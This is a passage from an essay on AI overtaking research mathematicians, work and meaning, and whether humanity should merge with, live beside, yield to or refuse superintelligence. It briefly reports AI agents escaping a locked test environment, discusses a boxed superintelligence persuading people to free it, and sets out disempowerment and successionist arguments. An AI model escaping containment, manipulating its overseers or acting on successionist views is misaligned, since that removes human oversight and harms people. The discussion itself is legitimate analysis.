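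A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He would prove any further theorems for enjoyment or edification. He took this as a sign that the singularity had already started, though very unevenly, since he still had to unload the dishwasher.

His November posts are more cheerful than that sounds. When AI proved a conjecture that bears his name, he joked in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that people should listen to him more, because his prediction had been right. Two weeks later, after AI had settled a central question about the limits of algebraic computation and found an algorithm his wife had spent about two years looking for, he wrote *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He called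 the drinking "thirsty" rather than sad. He also raised his confidence that P differs from NP, the most famous open question in his field, from 95 to 96 percent, so he evidently still cared about the answer. He was most frightened about the future his children would live in. These are the public posts of one funny writer, and they can't show how he will feel about his work in five years.

Others took it much harder. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who in 2022 won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, said he cried after the October release and woke his daughter. Thompson (2026) quotes him in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research." Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, had cried too. When Thompson asked why, he talked about a letter in which Archimedes hoped later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz feels the letter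 is addressed to people like him.

Thompson distinguishes this loss from bruised egos, wasted years and lost status. Strogatz could accept that a machine is faster than he is and still mourn the end of a conversation that has lasted more than two thousand years. But mathematicians can continue that conversation by studying the machines' proofs and writing better ones for one another, as Moshkovitz had begun to imagine. However, the machines' proofs may remove their reasons to do so.

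The mathematician David Bessis had noticed a small version of this problem before the summer. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he describes announcing his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never writing it up. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive" to do so. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton made a similar complaint about OpenAI, on a far larger scale. He wrote that open problems were a resource mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and that they gave the community long-term goals and a way to measure progress.

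Kevin Buzzard was leading a project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that computers can check when Anthropic's agents finished the job first. Yet in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he says he wakes up every morning excited about the future of mathematics. He also describes less happy colleagues, including a postdoc who was thinking of leaving research and a doctoral student who wondered what the point was after ChatGPT immediately proved a lemma the student was stuck on. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze refuses to use AI at all and says he will "die on that hill".

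Buzzard, Duminil-Copin, Strogatz and Scholze all have secure positions, so loss of income can't explain their different reactions. More likely, they wanted different things from mathematics. Some mathematicians enjoy the struggle itself. Anderson (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that hours of frustration are necessary for the feeling of illumination that follows. Others mostly want the answer. Miek Messerschmidt told Coda Story that he was relieved when Claude solved a problem that had stumped him, because he no longer had to pursue a dead end, though Claude's speed disconcerted him.

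Many mathematicians now say that the real aim was always human understanding. Scholze complains that the two newest record-setting elliptic curves came only as equations, from which "we didn't *learn* anything really", whereas an earlier record found by people came with a geometric explanation. Sceptics on social media reply that mathematicians are moving the goalposts. Jordan Ellenberg predicted something like this in 2014, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He wrote that if machines took over today's research, mathematicians would "reclassify that research as 'computation'".

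But Buzzard points out that the topologist William Thurston argued for the value of understanding in a well-known 1994 essay, long before mathematicians needed consolation about machines. The sceptics are right that the profession didn't pay people accordingly. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) describes an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records, and calls for departments to reward judgement, explanation and teaching instead. This could help mathematicians keep more of their status, but their work would still need funding.

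### The young mathematicians

Three doctoral students at MIT surveyed people who don't yet have secure positions. They received anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at about 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and published the results on October 29, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) report these figures:

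| Question | Worse | Better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a few months earlier | 70% | 9% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |
| Chance of getting a tenure-track job | 76% | 7% |
| Feelings about using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Participation in the survey was voluntary, and upset people may have been more willing to answer, so the true figures could be considerably milder. Although 81 percent of respondents had considered changing their plans, only 8 percent had decided to.

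The results mix loss of purpose with fear of unemployment. One respondent compared the $40,000 annual cost of a postdoc with $2,000 worth of AI for a professor. Someone who expects to lose work to cheaper AI may feel unmotivated even if they find the mathematics as absorbing as ever. DeepTech also describes damage to trust. A research group shared a problem with a visitor, who agreed to work on it without AI but emailed them a complete AI-generated proof a few days later. Some respondents have stopped talking about unfinished work, and so have lost some of the company that made research enjoyable.

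One survey question comes closer to isolating purpose. Senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in "proof digestion", which means turning the machines' proofs into something humans can follow. More than half of the respondents said they would leave if that were the only work left. This is surprising because they ranked deep understanding and beauty above solving problems as reasons for choosing mathematics, and people who mainly want to understand ought to be fairly happy to digest proofs.

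Some respondents doubted that anyone would fund this work, or that AI would leave it to humans for long. Another raised a different doubt, comparing an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. A person can test every plank and cross safely, but won't know why the bridge has to be there without having climbed through the valley. If that is right, understanding depends partly on the search, and people who are given the answer first miss some of the search and some of the understanding. This would weaken the consolation that Wolf's theory offers Ruth. But most people who understand calculus didn't discover it, which gives some reason to hope that the respondent is only partly right.

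Undergraduates may be changing what they worry about. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026), written by the organisers of a summer research programme in Duluth, Minnesota, reports that its 2026 students worried noticeably more than earlier groups about whether their results were important. Ambitious students used to worry about how many results they had. The organisers had to remind them that the summer was for learning how research works, including how to be stuck.

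### Go and chess

Go players have lived with superhuman machines for a decade. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later said losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his world. He had also been in a dispute with the Korean professional association since 2016, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

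Most professional Go players carried on after programs surpassed them, and they got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these were better than new moves had been in the past. The study did not measure whether players found the game worthwhile.

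Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player for most of this decade, was fifteen when AlphaGo beat Lee. Fans call him "Shintelligence" because his moves are so close to a computer's. He built his adult career after machines had surpassed human players, whereas Lee had already been a professional for twenty years when that happened. This supports Scripter's point that the first generation has the most to lose. It is also a reason to be careful with evidence from later generations, because anyone who would have minded too much could choose another career.

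Chess players have had longer to adjust, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The game has become far more popular since then. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, passed 100 million members in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and a television series about a chess prodigy. Superhuman programs didn't ruin chess for the public, and they made it easier for beginners to learn and for spectators to see who is winning. The number of Go players in Japan, however, has fallen a great deal, though much of that decline came before AlphaGo.

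These games are good evidence for Suits's view that people can care about obstacles they have chosen. They are weaker evidence about research because, as djbinder points out, Go is a contest between people, who can still compete however strong machines become. Mathematics is cumulative, so once somebody has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. Ruth can therefore no longer be the first to solve her problem, whereas a chess player can keep playing after a computer has found the best move.

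Mathematicians could still turn part of their work into a game, as students already do in olympiads, by competing to solve problems whose answers the organisers know. But adults who did this full-time would need an audience or rich patrons to support them, and chess provides a good living for only a few hundred people.

### Motivation after working with a machine

Most workers use AI as a helper rather than compete with it. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025, *Scientific Reports*) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people to see how this affects motivation. Participants did a short professional task, such as drafting an email or a performance review, with or without generative AI, and then did a different task. The main comparison was between people who used AI for the first task but not the second and people who worked alone on both.

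AI improved people's work on the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. People who used AI and then worked alone felt more in control, but less motivated by the task itself and more bored. The researchers reported in *Harvard Business Review* that motivation fell by 11 percent on average and boredom rose by 20 percent.

The drop came when people lost the machine's help. Walking feels slow after a car ride, but that doesn't mean cars make life pointless. The tasks were brief and fairly dull, and the participants had no careers or reputations at stake. Still, the experiments show a problem for anyone who hopes to do things the slow way for their own sake. Ruth would have to keep choosing, for years, to work without help right after seeing how easy the work is with it.

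A smaller experiment tested what happens when the result of work doesn't matter. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) paid 40 students to build Lego figures, with slightly less money for each successive figure. In one group, the finished figures collected on the desk. In the other, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next, and handed back the pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average before stopping and the second built 7.2, although the pay and the task were the same.

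The students cared whether anything remained of their work, even when it was only a row of toys. But they all built some figures, and a person's proof still exists after a machine proves the same theorem.

### Life without needed work

The most famous study of life without work took place in Marienthal, a village near Vienna that depended on a textile factory. The factory closed around 1930, leaving about three-quarters of the village's 478 families with nobody in regular work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, who published their study in 1933, combined interviews and official records with observations of daily life, including children's Christmas wishes and how fast people walked down the main street.

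The unemployed had more free time but did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging a fee. Men stood about in the street and walked slowly. When the researchers asked them to write down what they had done each hour, many could hardly remember anything between getting up and lunch.

The villagers seemed to have lost their sense of purpose, but they were also very poor. Of 100 families the researchers studied closely, they described 16 as unbroken (with an average monthly income of 34 schillings per adult), 48 as resigned (30 schillings), 11 as in despair (25 schillings) and 25 as apathetic (19 schillings). Families with more money coped better, so poverty must explain at least part of the apathy, unless apathetic families were worse at finding money.

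The women were as poor as the men, but they still had to cook, mend clothes and look after children, so their days stayed full. The researchers said the women had lost their pay but not their work. Being needed seems to have protected them from the men's aimlessness. Still, many said they would gladly go back to the factory, partly for the companionship.

A recent experiment separates income from work much more cleanly. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where people had very little to do. They gave some a simple part-time job, gave others about the same money without a job, and compared both with a control group. The job clearly improved mental well-being, while the cash alone did little. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. But a job brings routine, status and contact with others as well as purpose,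 and the experiment couldn't separate these.

Unlike the people of Marienthal, lottery winners have money and can keep their jobs. Richard Arvey and colleagues (2004) questioned 117 American winners, whose prizes averaged more than $3 million, and found that about 85 percent had carried on working. Winners who answer questionnaires may be unusually settled, but official records show something similar. Using Swedish registers, David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winning reduced annual earnings by only about 1 percent of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned roughly $1,000 a year less. Most people therefore get something from work besides money, or at least don't want to give up their usual life.

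Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) later surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after their wins. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than winners of small ones, so unearned money doesn't generally ruin people. But employers still needed the winners who kept their jobs, and those who quit could go back to work, which a person made redundant by machines couldn't do.

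| Group | Income | Status and company | Does anyone need the work? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men in Marienthal | Lost | Mostly lost | No | Long, empty days |
| Women in Marienthal | Lost | Partly lost | Yes, at home | Full days, but many missed the factory |
| Refugees given only cash | Improved | Unchanged | No | Little change in well-being |
| Lottery winners | Secure | Kept | Yes | Most keep working |
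| Chess and Go professionals | Mostly kept | Kept | Only as a contest between people | Most play on, and Go players improved |
| Mathematicians with tenure | Kept | Kept, but under threat | Less and less | Grief, excitement or both |
| Young mathematicians | Under threat | Under threat | Less and less | Most say they are less motivated |

Only the tenured mathematicians have kept their income, colleagues and reputation while their results are needed less. Their grief is the best evidence that being needed less hurts even without those other losses. How much it hurts varies a great deal, and some of them are happy.

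### Fears about meaning

Surveys of the general public provide weaker evidence about meaning than their headlines suggest. In a 2024 study in *Frontiers in Psychiatry*, Joud Mohammed Alkhalifah and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia online about AI. About 93 percent reported anxiety about meaninglessness, 96 percent anxiety about death, and 79 percent a sense of emptiness. The wording of the questionnaire probably encouraged these answers, because agreement was so high on every alarming item. If AI made that many people feel empty, it would be hard to miss even without a survey.

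Anthropic's much larger survey of Americans found that people worried most about jobs and about depending mentally on AI. A person can fear unemployment because they would lose income, purpose or both, so the results don't show how many people worry about losing purpose. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how they would feel if AI replaced them and their income continued, and then ask the same people again after it had happened.

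### How far mathematicians can stand for everyone

Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that many other professions could see their own future in mathematics, which he compared to a "canary in the coal mine". The comparison holds for nurses or electricians only if they would lose the same thing as mathematicians.

Research mathematicians may suffer more from redundancy than most people would, partly because they chose their work for its own sake to an unusual degree. Boston Review quotes the Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne, who decided on his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Hardly anyone takes a job sorting parcels for that reason. Mathematicians also prize being first, so a machine can take something from them by proving a result before they do, whereas a nurse who comforts a patient isn't trying to be first.

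In other ways their experience may be too mild. Professors still have salaries, students to teach and colleagues who admire what they did before 2026. Their neighbours still go to work, and no government has had to decide how to support them all. A town full of redundant workers would have fewer of these comforts, and Marienthal shows how quickly people can withdraw when they lose so much at once. Many retired people with good pensions enjoy life without paid work, but they can look back on decades when someone needed them.

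Small groups can still disprove sweeping claims. Duminil-Copin's tears are evidence against the idea that people will be fine as long as they have money, and Buzzard's excitement suggests that some people can find purpose in a field where machines are better. But we can't tell from a few prominent people or 268 volunteers what share of a population would react in each way. The reactions are also only months old. Lee retired more than three years after he lost to AlphaGo, so some mathematicians who are carrying on now may later stop, and some who are grieving may find new questions.

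The number of people who take up mathematics may matter more than how today's mathematicians feel. Henry Bradford, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, worries that bright young people will no longer have reasons to spend years refining their craft. Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, told the Washington Post that human expertise in mathematics might be "totally lost" (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If that happened, a survey of the remaining mathematicians might still find them content, because few people would be left to grieve.

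## Should humanity merge with its machines, live beside them, give way to them or stop?

If superintelligence arrived, humanity would have to find out what place it had left and whether any humans would come after it. Chalmers listed four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people have little or no contact with the machines. In inferiority, they share a world with them as lesser beings. In integration, they become superintelligent themselves, which Chalmers preferred because he wanted people to be the machines' peers. His list assumes that superintelligence already exists, so it leaves out a fifth option, which is not to build it, or not to build it yet.

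### Becoming a machine

Altman, like Chalmers, once chose merging. The Nation (2026) quotes a 2017 blog post in which he predicted that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants, and argued that merging with machines was our best chance of surviving superintelligence.

Chalmers thinks that a merger would eventually leave no biology. To match the machines' speed and capacity, people would probably have to upload their minds onto computers. In the quick version, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record its structure layer by layer and run a simulation of it. In the gradual version, tiny robots enter a living brain. Each one attaches to a neuron, learns how it responds to signals, takes over its work and moves on to the next. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing them all in a hundred months would mean replacing more than 300 a second. Nobody can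 do anything like this. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but the diagram doesn't show how each neuron behaves.

Suppose a man called Dave had one percent of his brain replaced every month, and each new part did exactly what the old part did. Dave would behave as before and keep saying that he was conscious. If he suddenly stopped being conscious, replacing one tiny part would have to switch his experience off, which seems very unlikely. If his experience faded, then at some stage he might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds that hard to believe too, and concludes that Dave would stay fully conscious throughout.

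Chalmers's argument assumes that a computer can copy everything about a neuron that matters. It also assumes that people can't be so wrong about their own experience, but a few are. Patients with Anton syndrome, blinded by brain damage, insist that they can see. But they bump into furniture, which Dave wouldn't do, so the syndrome weakens the argument without refuting it.

A conscious upload might still be somebody other than the person who was scanned. Suppose technicians upload Dave without harming him, which leaves two of them, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave keeps the house and the friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while the old brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave, and if it couldn't, uploading that destroys the brain would kill the person being uploaded.

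The gradual version leads to the opposite conclusion. After one month, 99 percent of Dave's brain is unchanged, and he is surely still Dave. Each later month changes no more than the first. By month 100 none of the original brain is left, but there was no month in which Dave died. If he can survive the change over a hundred months, he can presumably survive it over a hundred minutes, and perhaps in an instant.

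These arguments can't both be right. Someone who thinks Dave survives could say that he branches and lives on as both BioDave and DigiDave. Someone who thinks he dies could say that the intermediate stages matter. Many people would say that the ship of Theseus stays the same ship, but that a new ship built to the same plan is a different one. Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and would hesitate before the destructive kind. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 percent leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation into a body of new matter, and 31 percent leaned towards the view that the person dies.

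No experiment would settle whether a person survives uploading, because the upload would say "I'm still here" in either case. Chalmers expects most people to be convinced once their friends have uploaded and seem unchanged. He is probably right, but people would be just as convinced if uploading killed everyone who tried it. A whole society could die out this way and leave copies who were sure that nothing had gone wrong.

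So integration may turn out to be a form of succession, in which other beings replace humanity. Torres (2026) makes a political version of this point in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Most of the Silicon Valley thinkers Torres criticises want posthumans who are "extensions of us", rather than AI that replaces people, but Torres counts that as the end of the species too. But a species can end without anyone dying, much as Latin turned into French although no generation gave up its parents' language. Whether that would be a loss depends on what people had kept through the change.

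### Living apart

People who refused to merge could try to live apart from the machines. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island have driven off most visitors throughout their recorded history, and Indian law forbids outsiders to land. But they could not stop the Indian navy. Their isolation lasts because India chooses to respect it, and humans living apart from superintelligent machines would depend on the same kind of restraint. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter considered a scenario without that restraint, in which machines keep turning more matter into computers. People could flee for a while, but only the speed of light would limit how fast the machines could follow.

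Chalmers also considered the reverse, isolating the machines in a virtual world and watching them from outside. He concluded that perfect isolation would be impossible or pointless. A system that has no effect on people is no use to them, and a superintelligence that can talk to people can offer them cures for their diseases until somebody lets it out. He also said its makers should tell it as little as possible about humans, so that it couldn't work out how to persuade them. Developers have since trained their models on much of what people have written. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were far from superintelligent escaped from a locked test environment.

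### Comfortable and no longer in charge

Humans could become inferior to machines without the machines rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. If AI takes over the work, the systems will no longer need people, and people will have much less power to steer them.

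In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and about 70 percent of GDP is consumer spending. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Suppose AI workers become better and cheaper. A firm that keeps its human staff, or has them check every decision, loses business to one that doesn't. Young people see this coming and spend less time training, so they become easier to replace. Wages may rise at first, but in the simplified model Kulveit and colleagues present, they collapse before machines take over the last tasks.

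People could lose most of their share of the economy without becoming poor. Suppose household spending, funded by shares, pensions and state payments, grows by 3 percent a year while the whole economy grows by 15 percent. After 40 years, people would spend more than three times as much as today, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 70 percent to less than 1 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Most of the economy might then consist of machines building computers for purposes that no human understands. In absolute disempowerment, machines also outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford food even though entertainment costs almost nothing.

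Culture could also come to depend less on people. Songs, recipes and religions have always needed people to pass them on, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Ideas that machines write, recommend and read would not have that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, the moody personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. People posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Human culture might still flourish but have little influence on the wider society. Many Indigenous artists in North America, for example, have better tools and wider audiences than their grandparents had, but their communities have little influence over the society around them.

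Governments funded by oil need their people less, so they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and its police would be machines. Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the machines and paying everyone an income, would make people dependent on the state just when the state no longer needed them.

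Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one, which suggests that rights can outlast the conditions that produced them if people secure them early enough. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed nobody. Jedlička is right that such scenarios leave out resistance, of which the votes against data centres are an example. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people can't wait too long to resist, because strikes work only while employers need the workers.

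Some people who build AI have already accepted this future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but much better than everyone dying.

Even if a machine ruled well, people might lose the power they have when they act together. Most people have little influence individually as it is. One vote hardly ever decides a national election, and nobody voted for the industrial revolution. But on October 9, 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces let them pass. A month later the Berlin Wall was open. The crowd made a difference partly because the armed men facing it were human too. If machines ran the state, a crowd might have no more influence than a single marcher.

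So people would have no way to correct a ruler that went wrong. Some philosophers think people would have lost something even if the ruler never went wrong. Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master could always change his mind. A sick person might reasonably give up that kind of freedom for a cure. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be practically irreversible, so the generation that accepted the bargain would be accepting it for all its descendants. Chalmers found inferiority more attractive if the machines cared above all about human happiness, but he also warned that a superintelligence could satisfy people's values by changing them.

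### Making way for better beings

Chalmers passed over extinction quickly because hardly anyone would choose it for themselves, but some people recommend it for humanity, provided better minds follow. Moravec called these minds our "mind children". In this analogy, good parents hope their children will surpass them and don't feel robbed when the children inherit. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his view that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" and that we should welcome what comes next. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that AI may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist.

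The appealing comparison of machines with children overlooks the children humanity already has. We would not call parents generous if they left their house to a cleverer stranger and told their own children not to start families.

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a more careful argument in 2017. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to make artificial beings with every trait that matters morally, including consciousness.
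2. They will be able to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. When people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do it, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would support better lives if they went to artificial beings.
5. So humanity should let itself die out and leave its resources to them.

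Shiller doesn't want anyone to die early. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He calls this the "good and decent" thing to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty.

The argument depends most on its third step. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to get rich by wrecking the climate. But a different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and different children to be born, so the people who suffered in the ruined world could not say that another policy would have made *them* better off. Wrecking the climate must be wrong for some other reason, and Shiller suggests that it is wrong to choose a future with worse lives when a better one is available. If so, keeping the world human is open to the same criticism.

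A critic can answer that the people in the ruined world have bad lives, while ordinary human lives are merely less than perfect. We might have a duty not to create misery without having a duty to create the best beings possible. Shiller replies that benefits to the future must count for something, because nearly every large policy harms somebody in the far future and we would otherwise have to reject all those policies. This is a good reason to let benefits make up for harms, but a weaker reason to think that benefits could require people to end their own species.

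The fourth step looks doubtful if artificial beings can live in space. The Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so artificial beings could leave the planet to humans and give up almost no solar energy. Shiller allows that small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity. If his argument is revised to let humans remain, it still supports creating artificial beings.

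Consent is also a problem for his plan. Shiller rules out forcing anyone to stop having children, so humanity would die out only if practically everyone agreed to stop, and no group of billions has ever reached unanimous agreement. The Amish number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. If they continued at that rate while everyone else stopped having children, the population would be back to eight billion in less than three centuries.

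The first step may be the weakest, because nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious. If the successors felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy the better world. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that people can't directly observe one another's consciousness either, so they infer it from behaviour and could do the same with machines. But people also know that other humans have brains and a history like their own. A language model learns to imitate the way conscious people talk, so its descriptions of feelings are poor evidence that it has any.

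Those who want AI to succeed humanity often add that it could become our moral superior. If Kant was right that a fully rational being would also be moral, an intelligence explosion might also bring a rapid growth in goodness. Hume thought that any degree of intelligence could go with any goal. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view, on which the successors would be good only if their makers had managed to make them so.

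### Bootloaders

In 2026 this debate moved out of philosophy journals. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor". Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be just a tool. The organiser, Dan Faggella, replied that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with Carson, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of the article. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

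Elon Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and loads its main system. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped in 2014 that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but wrote in 2025 that it increasingly looked as if they were. By October 5, 2026, he no longer sounded sorry about it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post in which he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The AI researcher Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post doesn't say that people should disappear, although a bootloader does stop running once it has loaded the main system.

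Calling humanity a bootloader for superintelligence makes a cause sound like a purpose. Programmers write a bootloader to start something else, but nobody designed humanity. An asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago and allowed mammals to spread, but that doesn't mean the dinosaurs existed to make room for us. People may well create superintelligence, but they would still have to decide whether that counted as success.

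*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay, suggests that such ideas appeal to people because the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and people feel better if they can see being replaced as desirable, heroic or inevitable. That could explain why the idea is spreading, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Shiller can also explain his opponents' view psychologically, since the wish to survive is at least as strong a bias.

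### If nobody came after us

Shiller's argument works only if the change would do living people fairly little harm, and the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler has given a reason to think it would harm them a great deal. In his first thought experiment, you live a long, normal life but know that a catastrophe will kill everyone on Earth thirty days after your death. In the second, nobody dies early, but no more children are born. Scheffler thinks many people would despair in both cases. In the first case they might be grieving for their families, but in the second everyone they love lives out a normal life, so the despair must be partly about people who will never exist.

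Scheffler concludes that much of what people do now gets its point from future generations. A researcher working on a cancer cure that is sixty years away would have little reason to continue if nobody was going to be alive to need it. Strogatz's grief over the letter from Archimedes is a mild real example of this, because he is mourning a conversation that perhaps no one will continue.

These are guesses about how people would feel, and Scheffler may have overstated them. Friends would still enjoy a meal together, and an ageing population with no young people would need nurses more than ever. The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that if each generation takes its meaning from the next, life is a Ponzi scheme that must fail when the last generation has no successors. But a doctor who cures a child today has helped that child, even if the Sun eventually destroys the Earth. Scheffler needs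 only the weaker claim that many important projects would lose their point, which is hard to deny.

Shiller's peaceful ending is Scheffler's second experiment with artificial beings added, so a lot depends on whether they could replace the missing children. Danaher argues that they could, because future generations matter to our projects because they share our values and carry on our work, not because of their genes. He asks readers to imagine that the next generation are all beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and that a disaster will destroy them thirty days after the reader's death. He expects this to cause the same despair as the original story. Artificial offspring might even do better than human ones, because they could survive long journeys through space and continue our projects after the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

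Danaher's argument fits some projects better than others. Mathematicians could leave their theorems to androids, but a cancer researcher would gain nothing from heirs who can't get cancer. Danaher also says it is "very important" that our artificial offspring are not drastically different from us, with abilities within the human range or slightly beyond it, because otherwise they might stop caring about what we care about. Most accounts of the singularity would break this condition. Chalmers's superintelligence, for example, would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Danaher doesn't ask humans to stop having children, and would be happy to see both kinds of offspring side by side.

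### Not yet, or never

People could also decline to build superintelligence. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on more powerful AI, on the grounds that nothing else would reduce the risk of extinction to an acceptable level. Another argument for refusal rests on the value of what people already have, and would hold even if the machines were perfectly safe.

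A society could value human life and want it to continue without believing that humans are the best possible beings. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can have good reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could exchange it for something somewhat better. Few people would trade a friend for a wittier one. Similarly, the people of Iceland, who number about 400,000, could save themselves a good deal of trouble by switching to English. Instead they keep up Icelandic and coin words for new things, such as *tölva* for "computer". They do this because the language is theirs and they want it to continue, without claiming that it is better than English.

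Shiller would call this a bias, like favouring one's own race. But racism wrongs people who exist, whereas an artificial being that nobody has made cannot suffer from being left out. The comparison would become much fairer once conscious machines existed, because a society that oppressed them just for being machines would have no good defence against the charge of bias. The argument from continuity is therefore strongest before anyone builds them. In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, Al-Rodhan (2026) sees the same urgency and writes that humanity may be the last species with a chance to choose a different path.

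Someone with a fatal illness may not care much about a society's continuity. Refusing superintelligence means giving up whatever it could have done, which might include protecting humanity from itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, finds this reasoning in five speakers. They argue that refusing AI could be the more dangerous choice, because nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change already threaten humanity and AI could help to solve problems beyond present human abilities.

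About 60 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption. By this rough calculation, and counting only people now alive, delaying it by a year is worthwhile if the delay lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who thinks another year of safety research would lower that chance from 10 percent to 9 should therefore want to wait. The case for waiting is stronger if future generations count too, or if less powerful AI can deliver many of the same cures in the meantime.

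Even people who favour succession have a reason to wait. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and an artificial one is worth 200 if the successors are conscious and nothing if they aren't. With an 80 percent chance that they are, replacing humanity now is worth 160 on average. If people could find out first, the average would rise to 180, because humanity would be replaced only if the successors were conscious and would otherwise carry on. Waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than a ninth of that value, and a few centuries are a tiny part of a future that could last millions of years.

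Delay need not stop all work. Chalmers suggested designing the first intelligent machines to strongly dislike creating successors, which would give people time to study each generation before allowing the next. The limits that AI executives asked for in 2026 would have a similar purpose. Hutter thought it would be very difficult, but not impossible, to hold back such research, and compared society to a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but lacks the engines. Governments have had some success in holding back human cloning, though no army or company stood to gain much from it. Many countries banned the cloning of people soon after scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human baby.

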